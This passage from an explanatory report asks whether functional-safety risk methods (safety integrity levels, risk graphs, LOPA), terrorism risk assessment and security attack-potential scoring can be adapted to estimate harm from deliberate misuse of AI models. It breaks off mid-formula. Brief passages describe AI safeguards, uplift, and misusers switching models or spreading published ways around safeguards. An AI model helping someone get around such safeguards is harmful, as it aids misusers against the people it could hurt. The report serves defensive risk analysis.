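# Estimating the probability of harm from deliberate AI misuse: can functional safety methods be adapted?

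## How functional safety turns failure rates into a required level of protection

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment or software working correctly when needed. Engineers in the chemical, rail and car industries use its methods to work out how reliable a protective device has to be. They start from failure rates, such as how often a valve sticks or a control loop fails. When someone deliberately uses a working AI model to do harm, no component has failed, so the calculation needs a different input. It is not obvious what that input could be, or whether the rest of the method would still work with it.

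The central standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It applies to electronic safety systems in any industry. Other standards adapt it to particular industries, and most published worked examples use IEC 61511, the version for oil, gas and chemical plants.

### Demands, failures and integrity levels

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* reproduces both definitions from the 2016 edition of IEC 61511. A safety function is a protective action that keeps a hazard from causing harm. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure inside a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, or the vessel may rupture. The risk determines how dependably the safety function must work.

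Two quantities settle it. The demand rate is how often per year a situation arises in which the function must act. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function does not work when called on. For functions that act only rarely, the accident rate follows from the two together, as Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, explain. If the pressure climbs to 2.6 bar once in ten years and the valve fails to open one time in a hundred, the vessel ruptures about once in a thousand years. (For functions in constant use, such as the steering of a car, the PFD makes little sense, and the standard uses a failure rate per hour instead. The boundary lies at roughly one demand a year.)

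The PFD itself comes from a failure rate. A stuck valve gives no sign of being stuck until someone tests it or an emergency calls on it, and a fault that begins at a random moment between two tests stays hidden, on average, for half the interval. Foord and colleagues therefore give the approximation

PFD = T / (2 × MTTF)

where T is the time between tests and MTTF is the mean time to failure. A valve that sticks once in 50 years on average, with a test every year, has a PFD of 0.01. Testing it twice as often halves that.

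The standard sorts PFDs into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

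IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets 0.00001 as the lowest probability of failure on demand that can be claimed for a single system acting on rare demands. IEC took this to be about the best that a fairly complex system could achieve. In practice, engineers seldom get near it. On an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues describe as reasonably typical, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL at all, 18 needed SIL 1, and one needed SIL 2. Foord and colleagues treat a SIL 3 or SIL 4 result as a reason to re-examine the plant's design.

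### The risk graph

A team with 300 functions to assess wants a quick way to find the few that matter. The risk graph is a decision tree that turns four ratings into a required SIL. According to Baybutt's *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, it originated in a 1994 German standard. IEC 61508-5, the part of the standard that gives example methods for choosing a SIL, contains a version of it.

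The analyst takes one hazardous event and rates it as if the plant lacked the safety function being considered. The consequence (C) has four grades, from CA, the mildest, to CD. Exposure (F) is how much of the time people are in the danger zone, and the possibility of avoidance (P) is whether they could escape or stop the event once it had begun. Each of these has two grades. Together the three ratings lead to one of six rows. The demand rate (W), which has three grades, determines the column, and the cell where row and column meet shows the required protection. In the worst row, with many deaths likely, people usually present and escape almost impossible, the example graph shows SIL 3 for the lowest demand rate, SIL 4 for the middle one, and "b" for the highest, which means that no single safety function is enough. In the mildest row, no cell contains a SIL.

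These grades are only words until someone attaches numbers to them. Torres-Echeverria, in *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, summarises the example numbers from the American edition of IEC 61511:

| Parameter | Bands |
|---|---|
| Consequence (C), in expected deaths | CA: minor injury; CB: 0.01 to 0.1; CC: above 0.1 and up to 1; CD: above 1 |
| Exposure (F), as a share of time | FA: under 10%; FB: 10% or more |
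| Avoidance (P) | PA: all the conditions for escape hold; PB: at least one does not |
| Demand rate (W), per year | W1: under 0.1D; W2: 0.1D to D; W3: D to 10D |

Expected deaths are the number of people in the area multiplied by each person's chance of being killed by the event. That chance ranges from 0.01 for a small release of flammable or toxic material to 1 for an explosion. PA applies only if operators will learn that the safety system has failed, have an independent means of shutting down or getting everyone out, and have more than an hour, or at least clearly enough time, to do it.

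The D in the last row is a calibration factor, and calibration is the step on which everything else depends. It means adjusting the bands and the cells until the SILs that come out leave no more than a tolerable risk, which IEC defines as the risk that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, a set of university lecture slides, give the formula for each cell:

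required PFD = tolerable frequency / (F × P × W)

The worked example sets F at 0.1 or 1 and P at 0.3 or 1, and uses the highest demand rate in each band. Its fictional company tolerates an event of grade CD once in a million years. In the worst row, with a middle demand rate of at most 0.1 a year, the required PFD is 0.000001 divided by 0.1, or 0.00001. That is at the limit of SIL 4, and the calibrated graph has "b" in that cell. The standard's uncalibrated example graph has SIL 4 there, so a team that copied it would have relied on one device where this company's criteria call for more than one.

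*Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking under IEC 61508/61511* (Wass, 2004) derives a tolerable frequency from figures published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. The HSE treated an industrial site as unacceptable if an accident killing 50 people could be expected there once every 5,000 years, and as broadly acceptable at a hundredth of that frequency. Wass chose a value in between, once in 50,000 years, and scaled it to one death in 1,000 years for the whole site. Wass assumed that a typical site has about 100 separate scenarios that could kill one person, so the tolerable frequency for each is once in 100,000 years. With only ten scenarios, the tolerable frequency for each would be ten times higher. Even in an industrial plant, then, a SIL depends partly on a political judgement about acceptable deaths and partly on someone's count of scenarios,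 and better data on equipment failures would not change either of these.

### A worked example

Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a machine whose rotor can spin too fast, burst its casing and throw fragments at people nearby. They use layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which is related to the risk graph but more explicit. The analyst lists every cause and every existing barrier, then multiplies each cause's frequency by the probability that the barriers against it fail. The rotor can overspeed because the speed control fails (0.1 times a year), the machine loses its load (once a year) or the clutch fails (0.1 times a year). The speed control prevents nine in ten of the overspeeds that a lost load or failed clutch would otherwise cause, but it cannot prevent those caused by its own failure. This leaves 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21 overspeeds a year, which is the demand rate for a new safety function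 that would stop the machine.

An overspeed does not always kill someone, so the example reduces the frequency by a factor of ten because access to the area is restricted, and by another factor of ten because fragments do harm only if they hit someone. Without the new function, the machine would cause a fatal accident 0.0021 times a year, or about once in 480 years. The tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year. Dividing this by 0.0021 gives a required PFD of about 0.005, which is a risk reduction of 210 and therefore requires SIL 2. If nothing else in the system could fail, the valve that sticks once in 50 years would need a test slightly more often than every six months.

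The risk graph reaches the same level more crudely. With D set to 1, a demand rate of 0.21 falls in the band W2, and the calibration formula uses the top of that band, one demand a year. If the other figures stay the same, the required PFD is 0.001, which is barely within SIL 2 and almost five times stricter than the rotor needs. Analysts mostly accept such overshoot because the method is fast. Baybutt's more serious objection is that the graph combines the frequency of the initial cause and the failure of other safeguards into the single rating W, although these factors vary most between scenarios. Torres-Echeverria adds that even a well-designed risk graph cannot demonstrate that the remaining risk has fallen to any particular value.

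### Failures that have no rate

This method assumes that failures can be counted. IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time because a part has degraded. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, found the definition incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that change a bit in a computer's memory. Whatever the cause, the calculation needs only a predictable rate. Nobody can tell when a given valve will stick, but the rate at which such valves stick may well be predictable. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling industry definition, extends the idea to operators who make mistakes in routine tasks because they are tired or stressed. The method can therefore cover some human behaviour, since mistakes caused by inattention can also have a rate.

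Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove. Suppose a programmer sets the pressure vessel's valve to open at 26 bar when it should open at 2.6. The valve will stay shut every time the pressure reaches the danger point, even if it is new and regularly checked for rust. IEC conceded in 2010 that the probability of such failures cannot in general be quantified, so its standard sets requirements for how people specify, design, test and maintain a safety function. A developer who has met all the requirements for a given SIL may claim the corresponding PFD.

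Many failures are systematic. IEC's overview cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, where the primary cause was faulty specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, and installation in 6%. Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore in place before the equipment entered service. The sample is small, but it fits IEC's account of why SILs exist. Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and integrity levels were introduced because systematic failures had become so important in complex systems. The number attached to a SIL is therefore based partly on measurement and partly on the presumption that careful work has limited systematic failures as it usually does.

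### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The measured part holds only under assumptions that plant engineers seldom need to state. One is that causes do not react to defences. Fitting an overspeed trip does not make a clutch slip more often or in a different way, but a person who means harm may change plans on learning of a defence. Another is that rates stay fairly stable. The PFD formula uses one mean time to failure for the whole period, and a SIL chosen this year is supposed to suit the plant for years.

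The method also relies on past events to estimate how often future ones will occur. Baybutt wants companies to rate causes and safeguards from their own operating records, with generic industry data as the fallback. Foord and colleagues warn that demand rates are hard to establish without excellent records of incidents. Wass found that assessment teams without an experienced risk analyst could not make realistic estimates for events rarer than those in the band of once in 3 to 33 years. These problems arise even with accidents, in an industry that has recorded them for decades. Torres-Echeverria also points out that neither LOPA nor the risk graph allows for a common cause that disables several barriers together.

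IEC has not tried to extend the method to cover intent. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Apart from requirements in the hazard and risk analysis, IEC (2026) sets no binding requirements in the new edition for malevolent action and refers readers to separate security standards. The revised volume on choosing a SIL, also from IEC (2026), has the same exclusion, and its list of significant changes mentions only updated references and alignment with the other volumes. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, but as a class of software inside safety-related systems, which is a different problem from an AI model that works properly and serves a harmful purpose.

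### When nothing has failed

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions. It can write software, explain a chemical reaction, draft a letter in dozens of languages and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a working AI model to cause harm. Unlike in the cases above, no component has failed. A model that writes a persuasive letter for a swindler is working just as it does when it writes one for a charity. A valve that opens more reliably makes a plant safer, but a model that makes fewer mistakes can increase the risk of harm, because it is more useful to everyone who uses it, including the few who want to hurt someone. For example, a poisoner would get more help from a model that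 makes fewer chemistry errors.

Developers use safeguards, which are measures that make it harder to get harmful help from a model. They train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and ban accounts. A safeguard is much like a safety function, and it can fail like one, as when a classifier passes a request it should have blocked. But a safeguard is needed when someone decides to ask for harmful help, and maintenance logs don't record how often people make that decision.

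Harmful answers also differ in how much they add to the danger. Uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's or group's ability to do harm, compared with the other tools available to them. An answer that only repeats what is in a library book provides almost no uplift, even if it looks alarming. An answer that lets a beginner solve problems that used to take years of training may provide a lot, though the same answer may give an expert almost none.

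## Why the arithmetic fails when the cause is a person who decides

Risk analysts had to deal with intent long before capable AI models existed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government wanted to know which terrorist attacks to prepare for first, and its national laboratories proposed a method that engineers had developed to study accidents in nuclear reactors. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) divides everything that might go wrong into separate scenarios, estimates a probability and a consequence for each, and combines the results. For terrorism, analysts often reduced it to one formula:

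risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes one use of the formula, a seven-step procedure from 2006 for owners of critical infrastructure. The formula's structure is close to that of functional safety, with threat in place of the demand rate and vulnerability in place of the probability of failure on demand.

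The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) quotes a 1976 warning from Norman Rasmussen, who led the reactor study that introduced the method. He said the study assumed that failures were basically random, and that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. But in 2006, Richard Denning of Battelle, a research contractor, told reviewers that moving from reactor accidents to biological terrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides later released by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2008).

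### Factors that move together

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the three quantities vary independently. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that in terrorism they are correlated, so the product can be far from the right answer.

Suppose an analyst compares a warehouse with a railway station. Each has a 20% chance of being attacked in a given year, and a successful attack on either would kill 100 people. An attack on the warehouse would succeed half the time. The station has a guard for half the day. An attack there always fails when the guard is present and succeeds 80% of the time when the guard is away, so the station's average vulnerability is 40%. Multiplying the chance of attack, the chance of success and the number of deaths gives 10 expected deaths a year for the warehouse and 8 for the station, so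 the analyst funds security at the warehouse first. But attackers who watch the station will come when the guard is away. Their attacks will succeed 80% of the time, which raises the station's expected deaths to 16 a year and makes it the higher priority.

An analyst who knew about the watching could enter 80% instead of 40%, and the product would be correct again. The National Research Council accepts that such conditional probabilities can in principle still be multiplied, but it found feedback harder to represent. For example, if the station hires a second guard, the attackers may go to the warehouse instead, which raises the threat there even though nobody has changed anything at the warehouse.

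Cox also objected that risks estimated with the formula do not add up properly across targets, and that a list of risk scores does not tell a defender how best to divide a budget. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that ratings of low, medium and high, used instead of numbers, can rank risks worse than chance would when the least likely events have the largest impact, which is common in terrorism. Risk graphs also use bands, so anyone applying one to deliberate attacks has to address this problem.

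### Estimates that change what they estimate

Brown and Cox (2011) went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, arguing that an attacker's behaviour, unlike a valve's, may depend on the analysis itself.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, judging by how hard each would be to carry out. The attacker learns of the ranking and picks the third attack, because the defender has probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two look unlikely to work. The ranking is now wrong because the attacker knew about it. The two attacks the experts called most likely will not happen, and this would be true whichever attacks they had put at the top.

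Now suppose that the attacker has little idea which attack would work and trusts the defender's experts to know. This attacker chooses the attack they rank as most likely to succeed, so the estimate is self-fulfilling. The experts will seem to have been right, but a random ranking would have seemed just as accurate. Their ranking could be the same as in the previous case, because the cases differ only in how the attacker chooses, and the formula has no term for that.

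The arithmetic can also fail without a leaked analysis, if the attacker can choose when to attack. Suppose the chance of success on any given day is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the attacker waits until it reaches some minimum. An attacker who insists on at least 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who insists on at least 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The defences are the same, and inspections on random days would find an average vulnerability of 50%. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience. In a chemical plant, by contrast, the timing of a pressure surge does not depend on whether the relief valve is stuck.

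### Two attacks and one budget

Secrecy would solve the first two problems, so Brown and Cox also constructed a case in which the attacker knows nothing about the defender's analysis. The attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides know that A has a 0.3 chance of success and B a 0.6 chance. If the defender has done nothing, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, which cuts deaths from that attack to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts deaths from either attack to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success and will choose the attack more likely to work.

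If the attacker can learn nothing more before acting, the defender should expect the attacker to choose B and spend the whole budget on B. This leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits the budget.

Suppose, though, that the attacker can find out for certain whether B would work before choosing. There is a 0.6 chance that it would, and the attacker then carries it out. There is a 0.4 chance that it would not, and the attacker then turns to A, which succeeds three times in ten. Defending only B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 when the attacker uses B and another 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 when the attacker falls back on A, which comes to 576,000. Although the defender's original estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct, defending only the more likely target saves 36,000 fewer expected lives, because the attacker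 will learn whether B works after the defender has committed the budget.

Investigation matters only if it could change the attacker's choice between A and B. Suppose it could only move B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25. The attacker would choose B whatever the investigation found, because even B's lowest chance is higher than A's highest, so the defender should go back to defending B alone.

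Brown and Cox add a case in which the attacker can investigate both attacks fully and prefers A if both would work. The probability of A is then 0.3, the probability of B is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and 28% of the time the attacker gives up. Everything the defender knows is consistent with a threat to A of 0, 0.3 or 0.4. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set. Their remedy is robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence whose worst expected loss over the whole set is smallest. Their figures give these expected deaths:

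| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker investigates B | Attacker investigates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the budget has a worst case of 144,000 deaths, far better than either alternative, so the robust defender splits. But splitting leads to 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing, and a defender willing to put a probability on the attacker's research might not accept that. If the first two columns were the only possibilities, splitting would be better on average only when the chance that the attacker can investigate B is above 62.5%. Robust choice suits a defender who cannot credibly estimate that chance, but it can be too cautious for one who has good intelligence about the attacker.

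### Displacement and misleading records

Functional safety engineers normally deal with uncertain estimates by collecting more data. Brown and Cox's last example shows why that may not be enough. A defender has records of 2,111 past attacks of two types and can strengthen defences against only one type. The attacks came from two kinds of attacker, elite and ordinary, but the defender sees only the totals.

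| Successes / attempts | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers (what the defender sees) | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |

For each kind of attacker, type B is about twice as likely to succeed as type A. Type A's overall success rate is four times as high only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who went by the totals would spend the money on type A, which could push attackers towards type B, an effect analysts call displacement. If everyone moved and each group kept its current success rate with type B, overall success would rise from 29% to about 49%.

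The numbers are invented, and the 91% rests on only 11 attacks. Real elite attackers might also have had good reasons to prefer type A, such as a larger effect. Still, the defender's records are accurate and plentiful, yet they lead to the wrong conclusion, because past success rates depend on which attackers chose which attack, and a new defence changes those choices.

### The government's own assessment

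In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a probabilistic risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Its event tree, a diagram that branches wherever the outcome is uncertain, had 18 steps. Some steps were choices a terrorist would make, and experts supplied probabilities for the options.

In 2008, a National Academies committee reviewed this assessment in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The committee objected that DHS had modelled terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on the harm an attack would do. Its draft had said that the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee judged the resulting rankings likely to be skewed by an amount nobody could assess, and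 recommended that DHS not base decisions on them until it had corrected the deficiencies.

DHS (2008) rejected much of this before the final version came out. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' goals and reasoning, and that a simpler scoring method run in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. DHS also commissioned a poll of seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about relying on PRA alone but wanted to supplement it with other methods rather than replace it. However, the poll was about the method in general, and the respondents did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment.

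Both sides had a stake in the answer. The committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, was promoting an alternative model, and one of its members, Gerald Brown, later co-wrote Brown and Cox. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who did the polling, were defending PRA in print.

In 2010 a second committee, from the National Research Council, reviewed DHS's wider methods. It found threat, vulnerability and consequence a sensible way to break a problem down. It judged DHS's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which multiply the three, to be near the state of the art. For terrorism, it concluded that the product was "not an adequate calculation tool" because attackers respond to defences. Its objection was not to imprecision, since it noted that even mature assessments of natural hazards are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten. The committee warned that an analysis tends to overstate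 how well a defence works if it ignores attackers switching targets, and to understate it if it ignores deterrence. A standard safety margin therefore can't fix the estimate, because the direction of the error is unknown.

By then, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a part of DHS, had quietly stopped estimating one of the three factors when it distributed security grants. It set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, usually gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%, and measured consequence mainly by population. The committee advised the agency to state openly that population density was its main criterion.

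### Letting the attacker choose

Parnell's alternative makes the attacker's choice a result of the calculation. Parnell, Smith and Moxley, three professors at the West Point military academy, developed it in a paper announced in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009). In their defender-attacker-defender model, the defender first decides what to invest in, such as a vaccine stockpile, the attacker then chooses an attack, and the defender uses what the investment made available to limit the damage. Whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how many people it harms still depend on chance, but no expert has to guess which attack the terrorists will choose.

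An attacker's ability to choose can reverse the ranking of countermeasures. Suppose experts think that terrorists would choose a simple attack with probability 0.9 and a harder one with probability 0.1, and that the simple attack would kill 200 people on average and the harder one 1,000. In an event tree, the expected death tolls are 180 and 100, so the simple attack ranks first. A countermeasure that cuts the simple attack's toll to 50 appears to save 135 lives, while one that cuts the harder attack's toll to 150 appears to save only 85. But if the attacker chooses the deadliest option available, the first countermeasure saves nobody, because the attacker would use the harder attack anyway. The second saves 800 lives, because the attacker would switch to the simple attack and kill 200 people instead of 1,000.

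Each investment also changes the ranking, because it changes which option is best for the attacker. According to the National Academies, better defences also help by forcing terrorists to spread limited effort over more kinds of attack, which gives the defender more chances to catch them.

Models of this kind assume that terrorists know which attack would do the most harm. DHS reasonably objected that even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict this. DHS argued that such a model would need the consequences as the terrorists perceive them, and nobody has that data. In the example above, a group that doubts it can carry out the harder attack will choose the simple one, and the experts' 0.9 may be closer to the truth. The objection is weaker if attackers can get good advice on their options, which a capable AI model might provide.

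### The defence of a first estimate

Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues published the fullest defence of PRA in 2010. One of the three was the official who had managed the DHS assessment. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had already made much of the argument in a May 2008 note, which DHS attached to its reply to the Academies.

They began by observing that every probability is conditional on what the person stating it knows. This applies to an engineer's failure rate for a valve as much as to an analyst's probability of a terrorist attack. They saw "no fundamental difference" between the two, though the conditions may be harder to spell out for terrorists. An analyst can estimate the probability of attack given today's defences and terrorists' present aims and abilities, and must estimate it again when the defences change. Von Winterfeldt had done this in a study of protecting airliners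 against shoulder-fired missiles, where the protection was expected to deter attackers.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt also thought the numbers less arbitrary than critics suggested. Absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to judge, but relative ones are easier. Many people who could not say how likely a radiological attack is in the next ten years would still agree that it is likelier than a nuclear one, because it is easier to carry out. Event trees break a large question into smaller ones of this sort. The resulting expected loss is a useful first-order indicator of risk, and the benefit of a countermeasure is the amount by which it reduces that loss. They did not claim that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was sufficient, and they welcomed game theory and other tools alongside it, but wanted evidence that these were useful in practice too.

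After Brown and Cox published their examples, Ezell answered that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that an alternative would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also repeated their view that experts predict political conflict poorly.

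Ezell's side is right about the nature of probability, and Brown and Cox's own arithmetic supports this. Brown and Cox first work out what the attacker might learn, then multiply probabilities to get the figure of 576,000 lives. They are right that a defender who skips the first step can choose the wrong defence even with good estimates. The two sides still disagree about how often a defender can do that step well. Ezell's advice to estimate again after every change in defences is sound, but following it requires predicting the attacker's response, which is what the critics wanted analysts to model.

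### Rankings, totals and crowds

The errors in these examples mostly affect rankings. The self-defeating estimate is wrong about which of the five attacks will be chosen, but one attack still takes place. In the two-attack example, the threat to A ranges from 0 to 0.4 depending on what the attacker can learn, but the expected toll with no defences ranges only from 600,000 to 720,000. That 20% difference is small compared with the tenfold steps between safety integrity levels. An estimate can therefore be good enough for judging whether the total risk is tolerable even when it is useless for deciding which target to protect.

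Brown and Cox assumed, however, that someone was ready to attack, and whether anyone is ready is the most important thing to know when estimating the overall level of risk. Deterrence also affects that level. When the attacker can investigate both options, the chance of any attack falls from 1 to 0.72. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest risk to the defender, but without defences the expected deaths are still 720,000, because every attack that goes ahead succeeds.

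Many people who misuse AI are nothing like the attacker in these examples. Someone who uses an AI model to write fraudulent letters has probably never read a risk assessment, so self-defeating and self-fulfilling estimates are much less of a problem. With many people, the total is also easier to predict, much like the number of failures in a large stock of valves. If 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of attempting a fraud in a given year, and decide independently, there will be about 100 attempts, usually between 80 and 120. But if a single group has a 1% chance of attempting an attack, there will almost certainly be no attempts, and the record will provide very little evidence about the risk.

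Displacement still occurs when there are many attackers. A swindler whose request one model refuses can try another, and needs to know only that the first one refused. Pooled success rates are still misleading, because beginners and experts use the same models and may prefer different kinds of attack. The attackers' decisions also may not be independent. If someone publishes a way around a safeguard, thousands of people may try it in the same week, much as a single common cause can disable several barriers in a plant.

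The more elaborate models of an attacker's reasoning are poorly suited to large numbers of unskilled people acting separately. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) suggests that adversarial risk analysis, which models an opponent's strategic choices, might suit cases with a few actors whose goals and abilities the analyst knows fairly accurately, but would be hard to use on opportunistic terrorists. For unskilled people acting separately, a rate that analysts revise whenever safeguards change may be the better tool. Such a rate may suit a skilled group less well, because the group can study a developer's published safety tests and use them as Brown and Cox's attacker uses the defender's ranking.

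## Rating an attack by the effort it takes

Security engineers who certify bank cards or design car electronics also have to plan for attackers who choose when and what to attack. They mostly estimate how much time, skill, information, access and equipment an attack would take, rather than how likely it is, and they design the product to make the required effort high enough.

### From safety standards to security standards

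IEC 61508 leaves deliberate acts to separate security standards, but the car industry has worked out in more detail how its safety and security standards connect. ISO 26262, the version of IEC 61508 for cars, rates a hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could keep control. For attacks, manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Its only normative reference is to the part of ISO 26262 that contains these ratings, which is also the source of its injury scale. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, counted 15 citations of ISO 26262 in ISO/SAE 21434.

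ISO/SAE defines risk in terms of impact and attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out a given series of deliberate actions. Attack feasibility replaces the event frequency that safety engineers estimate. Both standards can use the same scale for harm, because a crash is equally bad whether a worn part or an attacker caused it.

### Five factors and a sum

The usual way of rating difficulty comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. An evaluator looks for ways to break the product and gives each one an attack potential, a score for the effort it needs. The rules are in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which has a counterpart in the standard ISO/IEC 18045. They assign points for five factors:

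| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

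Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, and critical knowledge is what only a few individuals have. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. The evaluator rates it easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If the window is too short for the attack to work, the evaluator gives no points and treats the attack as impossible. This would apply if an attack on a secret key took two weeks and the owner changed the key every week.

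In a worked example from Common Criteria, a system protects its accounts with a code of at least four digits, all different and not in sequence, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. The terminal accepts about 60 guesses an hour before it locks, so an attacker would need 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. Anyone could do this without special skill, equipment or information, and nobody controls access to the terminals. The attack therefore scores only one point, for time, which is too low to earn any rating.

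The attacker's motivation is not one of the five factors. According to Common Criteria, strong motivation suggests that an attack is coming and a complete lack of it suggests that none is, but motivation between these extremes is hard to convert into a probability. Motivation affects the rating only indirectly. A determined attacker will acquire more skill and better equipment, and developers consider this when deciding what kind of attacker their product should withstand.

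### What a product must resist

Developers state that decision by choosing one of five classes, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 (the label stands for vulnerability assessment and vulnerability analysis). The evaluator then adds up the points for every attack that works and compares the totals with this table:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential it needs | Classes the product can still meet |
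|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | none |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | all five |

Suppose a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and the evaluator finds a working attack that scores 21 points. The product fails, because AVA_VAN.5 requires it to withstand every attack that scores below 25. The same finding would be acceptable in a product that claimed AVA_VAN.4.

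Unlike a safety integrity level, an AVA_VAN class contains no probability or frequency. Attackers may target one product every day and never target another in the same class, and an evaluator does not need to know how often either is attacked.

The points are a convention. According to Common Criteria, they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Certifiers adjust them in practice. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists access to sample devices separately from the window of opportunity.

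### Attack feasibility in cars

ISO/SAE 21434 uses four levels of attack feasibility: high, medium, low and very low. High feasibility means an attack takes little effort, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to attack potential. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes three permitted ways of choosing the level.

One is to add up the same five factors. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The points match those of Common Criteria except for time, where the car standard generally gives far fewer points. It gives 0 points for up to a week, 1 for up to a month, 4 for up to six months, 10 for up to three years and 19 for anything longer. Six months of work therefore adds 4 points to the total for a car and 17 for a smartcard.

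Another option borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to rate flaws in their products. Its exploitability score is

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

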